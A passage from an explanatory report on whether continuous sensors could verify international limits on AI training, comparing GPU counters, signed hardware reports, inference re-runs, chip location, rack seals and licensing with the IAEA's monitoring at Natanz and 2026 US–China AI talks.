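AI chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs already have counters for power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data transfer, which operators use to manage their machines. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether nine of these counters, read once a second, were enough to recognise training. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with workloads that included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

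Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. Software that had learned from one type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but software that had learned from consumer chips was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads was between 43% and 87%.

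The counters give no access to a model's weights, training data or code, which makes them less intrusive than a fast current probe. They are also free and already installed. They measure something useful, but the operator's own software reads them, so the readings are not authenticated in the sense used at Natanz. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some protected hardware would stop the operator from switching off or replacing the readings.

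*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. The smaller processor would monitor the chips' work and sign statements about it with a private key. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the key, as the IAEA's electronic optical seal does, and it could also be set to disable the AI chip permanently. Processors in different enclosures could exchange authenticated messages to produce joint statements about a training run that used thousands of chips.

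A signed statement could, for example, confirm only that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Signed reports could therefore be the most informative of the candidates and one of the least intrusive, provided that both sides trust the chip's design and manufacture. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider establishing this trust one of the main unsolved problems, and add that owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

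The full enclosure is a proposal, but some of its components exist. Many chips can already check their own software when they start up and process data in encrypted form. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the hardware into new chips and retrofitting it to existing ones.

### Re-running samples of reported work

Inspectors could also check an operator's report by repeating part of the computation. If the operator says that a certain model produced a certain answer, a trusted computer can run that model on the same request and compare the results. This is more like analysing a UF6 sample in a laboratory than monitoring with an always-on sensor, but continuous records could supply the samples.

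Rerunning a request usually fails to reproduce the answer exactly, even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip, its software and how many other requests it is handling. A small difference can change one word, and every later word may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same request 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always pick the most likely word.

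The method compares answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The trusted computer receives the operator's whole answer and works out which token it would have chosen at each point, given the operator's preceding text. Both sides use the same seed, the starting value for the model's random choices, and more than 98% of tokens then match. In an answer of 300 tokens, up to six might differ for innocent reasons, so the method measures how large the disagreements are and averages them.

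The researchers tested the method on substitutions that a provider might make to save money, such as compressing the model's weights to a 4-bit format. With 300 tokens, it ranked a compressed model as more suspicious than an honest one in over 99.9% of comparisons. A variant that also compares the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the operator and the checker used different types of chip.

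Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it because the trusted computer can process all the answer's tokens at once. This is three to five times as fast as generating them, so checking 1% of answers would take 0.2% to 0.33% of the computing that produced all of them.

A random sample can be small. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

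1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator that misreports one record in 1,000. Checking 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of revealing this, however many records there are. The calculation assumes that each check gives a clear result, but re-running can't always give one for a single short answer.

Training is harder to repeat because each step depends on the one before. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The operator saves intermediate results at chosen points in the model and hands over their hashes. A client can later select steps and layers to check, and a trusted execution environment (a protected area inside a processor) recomputes them from the saved results. AFTUNE was designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model, not for treaty inspectors.

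The checking computer has to hold the model's weights and the users' requests, which are among the most valuable secrets in the building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore want it to run in a separate cluster that both sides can physically secure. Cryptographic proofs could in theory confirm a result without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token of output from a fairly small model.

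Karvonen and colleagues have released working software for checking inference. It can show that declared work was genuine but can't detect work the operator didn't declare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore pair re-runs of declared work with power sensors, which could show whether that work accounts for all the energy the site used.

### Chip location

An agreement might also limit where chips can be. A chip that holds a private key could sign a reply to a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most about 300 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area, though network delays make the estimate less precise.

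The result shows roughly where the chip is but nothing about its workload. It reveals the site's location, which an inspected operator would have declared anyway. Rahman and Tajdari describe research on locating chips as a way to establish whether it is feasible, and argue that location and registration are not enough unless a regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

### Seals on racks and cables

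A seal on a rack would keep an earlier chip count valid, as seals at Natanz did for stored centrifuges, and would protect any probe inside. At eight chips per server and four servers per rack, 10,000 chips fill about 313 racks. Putting one seal on each rack would take far fewer seals than the roughly 2,000 the IAEA had in Iran.

Racks in use need frequent repairs. If 1% of 10,000 chips failed each month, staff would have to replace about 100, or more than three a day. Inspectors would need electronic seals rather than metal ones, along with cameras or fresh counts, as they would for a store of spare centrifuges.

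Seals on network cables could limit the workload without measuring it. Suppose an agreement allowed a site to run its 10,000 chips only as 100 separate groups of 100. A single group would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed earlier. As long as the seals were intact and the groups had no other way to exchange data, no training run at the site could come close to the threshold. The operator would reveal its cable layout but nothing about its models or users. It also could not train large models there for permitted purposes.

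Of the candidates, only the seals have been used in inspections for decades. Adapting them to AI hardware still requires new engineering, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still needs to be designed and manufactured.

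## Whether the Iranian arrangement would transfer to AI

Proposals for an international AI inspectorate are often modeled on the IAEA. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear models appear to dominate thinking about AI governance, particularly in proposals on catastrophic risk and international security. For always-on sensors, the comparison depends on six premises, and events in Iran tested each of them to some extent.

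| Premise | How far it held in Iran |
|---|---|
| Some measurable quantity tracks the restricted activity | Yes: the enrichment level, which the deal capped at 3.67% |
| Inspectors can measure it without exposing secrets | Mostly: the deal provided for readings to go to a room on the site, though Iran still feared espionage |
| Inspectors can trust a sensor on the host's premises | Largely: the IAEA sealed the monitor and encrypted its data, but relied partly on the operator's pressure signal |
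| Inspectors know the sites that matter and have sensors there | Partly: until 2023 only FEP had a monitor |
| Inspectors see a violation early enough to act | Yes, at the declared plants: the deal aimed at a margin of a year |
| The host keeps allowing the sensors | No |

The conclusion that sensors could verify an AI agreement by themselves depends on all six assumptions. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and treated them as independent, should be only 53% sure of the conclusion. Inspectors can often make up for a weak sensor with other tools, as they did at Natanz with samples and scales, but not for losing access to the building.

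### A quantity that tracks the rule

Each header pipe at Natanz carried a single gas, whose enrichment level changed only when the operator ran the cascades differently or changed their feed. AI chips are general-purpose and can switch from answering a user's request to training a model within seconds, so inspectors would have to keep checking what each chip is doing.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but that no comparable method detects in advance the harm an AI system might do. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what the parts of a model do, has not yet produced evidence that all AI experts would accept.

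This is a fair objection to a rule about harm, but a rule can limit an earlier step instead. The monitor at Natanz measured enrichment rather than detecting weapons, and negotiators had limited enrichment because a bomb depends on it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), recommends the same approach for AI and compares it to controlling coal and steel instead of tanks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also points out that a nuclear explosion and a large language model both require finite physical inputs.

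*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the amount of computation in a model's initial training as a proxy for danger. The team would ideally restrict dangerous development directly, but considers the science of AI safety too immature to define which development is dangerous.

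Training computation becomes a worse proxy for a model's capability over time. Uranium enriched to 90% is as useful in a bomb today as it was in 2015, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, an eighth as much. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each request, and a limit on training wouldn't restrict that.

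Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve. Each reduction would bring smaller sites and more ordinary work under inspection. Negotiators would also struggle to agree on an initial threshold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Negotiators in 2015 could work backwards from a bomb to a limit on enrichment, but AI negotiators have no agreed endpoint to work back from. They could therefore write a measurable rule about training computation, but not one that simply forbids dangerous models.

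### Secrets in the data centre

Iran limited where enrichment readings could be sent, even though each reading is a single number. The sensors that reveal most about AI work may also expose a model's weights or users' text, and states will want to use AI for military and intelligence work. Harack and colleagues describe two earlier cases in which concerns about secrecy blocked inspection. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers could use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, potentially including trade secrets.

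Their solution for AI resembles the fingerprinting device described in the previous section. The other state would receive only short strings that identify the operator's data, and the operator would later send the data to a secure facility. Harack and colleagues want this to be a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together. Its computers would run the other state's tests on the data and release only the results.

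The tests have to stay secret too. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator that has seen the questions could train a model to pass.

Existing technology can do part of this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data during processing, to show how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to each other. Harack considers this probably good enough for commercial models. He wouldn't rely on it for state secrets, because it wasn't designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

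The neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies because it would hold copies of both sides' model weights, and anyone who stole a copy would have the model itself. Nuclear rivals have accepted imperfect protection before, but they risked revealing less. Under New START, a US–Russian treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under soft covers that hid their technical details, and nobody could build a warhead from a glimpse of its outline.

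### Trust in the device

IAEA engineers turned the OLEM into working equipment themselves, so the agency knew what was inside it. Inspectors would know much less about an AI chip, because chip companies guard their designs and production methods. Harack and colleagues also point out that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The inspecting state therefore can't rule out a hidden circuit that signs false reports, and the host can't rule out one that spies on it.

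Taking apart a random sample, which destroys the chips, would help only if many had been altered. If 5% of 1,000 chips contained a hidden circuit, taking apart 60 would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one. If only one chip contained it, the chance would be 6%.

For this reason Harack and colleagues see more promise in devices outside the chip, such as recorders in the network equipment. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could produce them together in an older factory or test them afterwards. The states could also use the chips' own security features in parallel, so that a flaw in one system would not defeat both.

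A recorder outside the chip has the same weakness as the operator's pressure gauge at Natanz, because it can sign only the data that reaches it. If an operator ran an extra cable around the recorder, it would keep producing genuine but incomplete data. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors would examine all the hardware and then monitor it continuously to prevent this.

No public evidence shows that Iran tampered with the monitor. But Iran had little reason to, so its record is weak evidence that such protection would work against a determined state.

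### Unknown sites

Nuclear safeguards have worked well at the sites inspectors know about. By 2023, according to Baker, no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard inspection treaty. But inspectors under these agreements repeatedly missed secret facilities, including in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared ones. When this came to light in 1991, states strengthened inspection and created the Additional Protocol. Good sensors at declared sites may give a violator a reason to build elsewhere.

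A violator would have more places to hide AI work. Miles Brundage, one of Harack's co-authors, thinks that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres, because each requires billions of dollars, but that the top 100 would be much harder to track and the top 1,000 harder still. He wrote this in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the attacks of June 2025.

An operator could also divide a training run among sites. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, 100 sites with 1,000 chips each could together perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, with each site doing 1% of the work. Harack and colleagues assume that such decentralised training will lose little efficiency, so their scheme has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

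The best way to find hidden sites may be to count chips before they reach any site. Each chip that inspectors can account for also leaves one fewer for secret use. Brundage considers counting chips easier than tracking nuclear supplies, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from another, ASML in the Netherlands.

Inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip. If a state had a million chips and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. To make the same computation take a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 7,900 chips, or 99.2%. AI Frontiers doubts that controls on chips can hold, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips to China. It also expects Chinese companies could eventually match the leading manufacturers. Harack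 and colleagues themselves warn that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover those too.

Where inspectors do know the sites, random checks make it hard to hide a run by splitting it up. Suppose an operator splits a run into 1,000 small jobs and inspectors examine a random 1% of all jobs. The chance that they would pick none of the 1,000 is less than one in 20,000, but they would still have to recognise any job they picked as part of a larger run.

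Armed forces may refuse to reveal where their chips are. Baker replies that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Harack and colleagues suggest studying sealed, monitored data centres in containers, which a state could move to undisclosed places.

### Warning time

A state's breakout time is how long it would need to produce a weapon once it decided to. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's at a year or more, which left enough time to wait for slow laboratory results.

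AI has no established equivalent. Brundage thinks a very specific but important change could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he accepts that the most dangerous activities may take months. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI governance has to operate at "software speed" and that traditional treaties may be too slow.

For a limit on training, the warning time depends mainly on the number of chips. The table uses the same chip speed as before.

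| Chips | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Time for the last tenth of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

In early 2023, inspectors at Fordow took samples that contained particles enriched to 83.7%, and the IAEA reported the finding to its member states 37 days later. A site with 100,000 chips could have completed the whole run in that time. A continuous sensor would remove the laboratory delay, but governments would still need time to decide on a response.

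An operator could lawfully stop just short of the limit, save the model and finish the training later. This would resemble holding a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little more work to reach 90%. The 2015 negotiators addressed this problem by setting limits far below weapons grade, and an AI agreement could do the same. If danger began at 10²⁷ operations and the limit were 10²⁵, a site with 100,000 chips would need another 286 days after crossing the limit to reach the dangerous level. But nobody knows where danger begins, and Meta's Llama 3, which took about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the earlier estimate, would already have used about three times that limit.

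In AI, a violation that inspectors discover late is also harder to undo. A state can dilute enriched uranium or ship it abroad, but a finished model is a file, and copies could be elsewhere before anyone responds. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive.

Sensors might still deter violations that they reveal too late to stop. Harack and colleagues draw on the theory of repeated games, in which players keep an agreement if they expect the other side to detect and punish cheating. Suppose that a month is worth 3 points to a state while both sides comply, 5 while it cheats undetected, and 1 after the agreement has collapsed, and that the state values each month 10% less than the one before. Cheating for k months before the other side finds out then pays only if:

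0.9ᵏ < (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

With these numbers, compliance is the better choice if cheating is detected within six months, but not if detection takes seven. This result depends on the other side still being able to punish the cheater afterwards, which it would not be if the forbidden model gave its owner a lasting military advantage.

An alarm is of little use against a violation that takes seconds. Brundage gives the example of a company that disables an important safety feature because it slows down automated AI research. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help track such changes, but thinks nobody yet knows how feasible that is.

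### The host's consent

The monitor at Natanz was still working when Iran cut off its data, and Iran kept enriching uranium after inspectors took the monitor down. An AI company or state that forced the removal of sensors could also keep computing.

Some always-on sensors can operate without the consent of the state being monitored. Baker describes the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 300 stations that detects nuclear tests, and reports that it registered all six of North Korea's. An underground explosion sends waves through the ground into other countries, so North Korea had no sensor to remove. Computation produces no comparable signal abroad. Satellites and spies can reveal investments in chips and power supplies, but Harack and colleagues judge that they can't reliably show what a rival's data centres are computing. Sensors for AI would therefore have to stay inside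 the data centres. There are three main ideas for giving hosts a reason to keep them: reciprocal monitoring, chips that need renewed licences, and agreed consequences for withdrawal.

Under the 2015 deal, only Iran hosted the special monitors, so when it cut off the data, it did not lose any monitoring of other countries' plants. If the United States and China monitored each other, a state that expelled the other's sensors would have to expect its own to be expelled in return.

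Reciprocity has worked in nuclear arms control. The United States and Russia inspected each other under several treaties. During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons offered to accept IAEA safeguards on their own commercial plants. Baker reports that these offers were critical in easing fears that inspection would put other states' nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

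Reciprocal monitoring gives less protection in a crisis. START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, allowed either side to suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces, because neither would risk those forces' survival for the sake of inspection. Reciprocal monitoring also can't restrain a state that has decided the agreement no longer serves it. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and then left the treaty.

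If chips needed licences, a country that withdrew would lose computing power even if the other side did nothing. Each chip would need a digitally signed permit with an expiry date, and would slow down or stop when the permit ran out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests hardware-enabled licences for the related purpose of detecting unauthorised code when someone uses a finished model.

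The permits would have to expire before a violator could finish a run. If a host with 100,000 chips expelled inspectors just after receiving 30-day permits, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations a day before the permits expired. With seven-day permits, it could complete only about a quarter of the run.

Agreeing on who issues the permits would be harder. An American office that licensed chips in China could shut down Chinese AI services in a trade dispute, while a Chinese office could keep renewing its own permits after inspectors left. A joint office that needed both governments' approval would avoid these problems, but either government could then stop the chips in both countries by withholding its approval. Harack and colleagues note that the location of a licensing system affects how likely states think it is that one of them will leave the agreement.

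Chips also need new features to enforce such permits. Harack and colleagues expect that, even with an acceptable design, new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all computing power. Older chips would keep running without permits.

An agreement could specify the consequences of withdrawal in advance. For example, it could require six months' notice, oblige the host to keep the sensors running during that period, and list the exports that would stop if the host removed the sensors early. The 2015 deal instead gave Iran grounds to stop meeting its own commitments if sanctions returned.

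Consequences for breaking the rules matter only if someone is willing and able to impose them. Brundage's main lesson from Iran is that an inspectorate can establish the facts without settling what to do about a state that breaks the rules. He writes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet Israel still bombed Iran. He adds that the crisis might not have happened if the deal had survived. Lawfare has also examined the difficulties international inspectorates met in Iran, Syria and Russia, and warns that any "IAEA for AI" has to allow for them.

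No third party could enforce a penalty against the United States or China, so each would need a response it could carry out alone, such as withholding chips or ending its own compliance. Reciprocal monitoring is the most practical remedy because it provides such a response and needs no new chips. Licences would put more pressure on a state that wanted to leave, which also makes states less likely to accept them.

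### Supporters and doubters

Harack and colleagues give the clearest timetable for verification, rating what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
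| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They think that focused work could produce and deploy devices outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months. Installation would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full verification. They deliberately make cautious assumptions about technology: that small data centres matter and that algorithms improve quickly. They are less cautious about politics, and write that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

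Baker calls his position "qualified optimism". He roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections or less, including the disruption to the sites. The estimate covers only inspections and assumes the rules are limited to very large-scale AI development. Making and using special chips would cost more, and he expects research would be needed to keep that affordable. In 2023, he thought states were probably less willing to bear the costs of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

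Continuous monitoring may not always be worth the money. Under the INF Treaty and START I, inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a few missile factories, but the negotiators of New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team is less optimistic about technology. It thinks many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspection can often replace them. It assumes substantial political will from the start.

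A commentary in AI Frontiers opposes the nuclear model altogether. It argues that AI is useful across the whole economy and has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and that chips are a poor substitute for one. It favors improving existing national and international bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and argues that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical measures.

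Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) stresses a political difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable risk after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and deep fear of nuclear war was a key reason for founding the IAEA. No AI disaster has had a comparable effect on governments.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the IAEA model. It lists three main criticisms: that states don't agree on the risks of advanced AI, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has failed. It answers the last by noting that the IAEA has been remarkably successful by most assessments. The criticism about software is weaker against a rule on data centres, because software needs physical chips.

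The two camps are partly answering different questions. AI Frontiers argues mainly that governments can't stop AI from spreading, whereas Harack and colleagues ask whether states that have accepted a rule can check that the others are following it. States could fail to stop the spread and still be able to check compliance. But the argument about chips matters to both questions, because inspectors who lose track of a few per cent of the chips could miss a large training run.

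### Demand for verification in 2026

In July 2026, an open letter called for efforts to pace the development of AI. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* links the letter to a need for tools that would let the two countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* argues that Britain should invest in the field. Official bodies had shown interest earlier. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on how to verify claims about advanced AI systems. The two 2026 posts were written by supporters of verification, so they are weak evidence of whether governments would accept it.

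The US and Chinese governments have agreed on more modest steps. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

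Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to notify each other of incidents but did not expect comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

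The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global AI regulation. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

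Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Sensors in data centres would be little help in checking this. The commitment is close to the regulation of AI-enabled weapons, which Harack and colleagues expect to remain hard to verify even after five years of work. Each government chooses to share its incident reports and testing practices, so these don't require sensors either. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, which is the kind of rule that always-on sensors would do most to help verify.

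Baker's history of nuclear inspection gives some reason to take small steps seriously. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. In the 1960s they expanded to all declared nuclear facilities in a state, and in the 1990s many states accepted measures against undeclared ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments can strengthen later. An incident channel could build some trust, but it would give neither country experience of inspectors in its data centres. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
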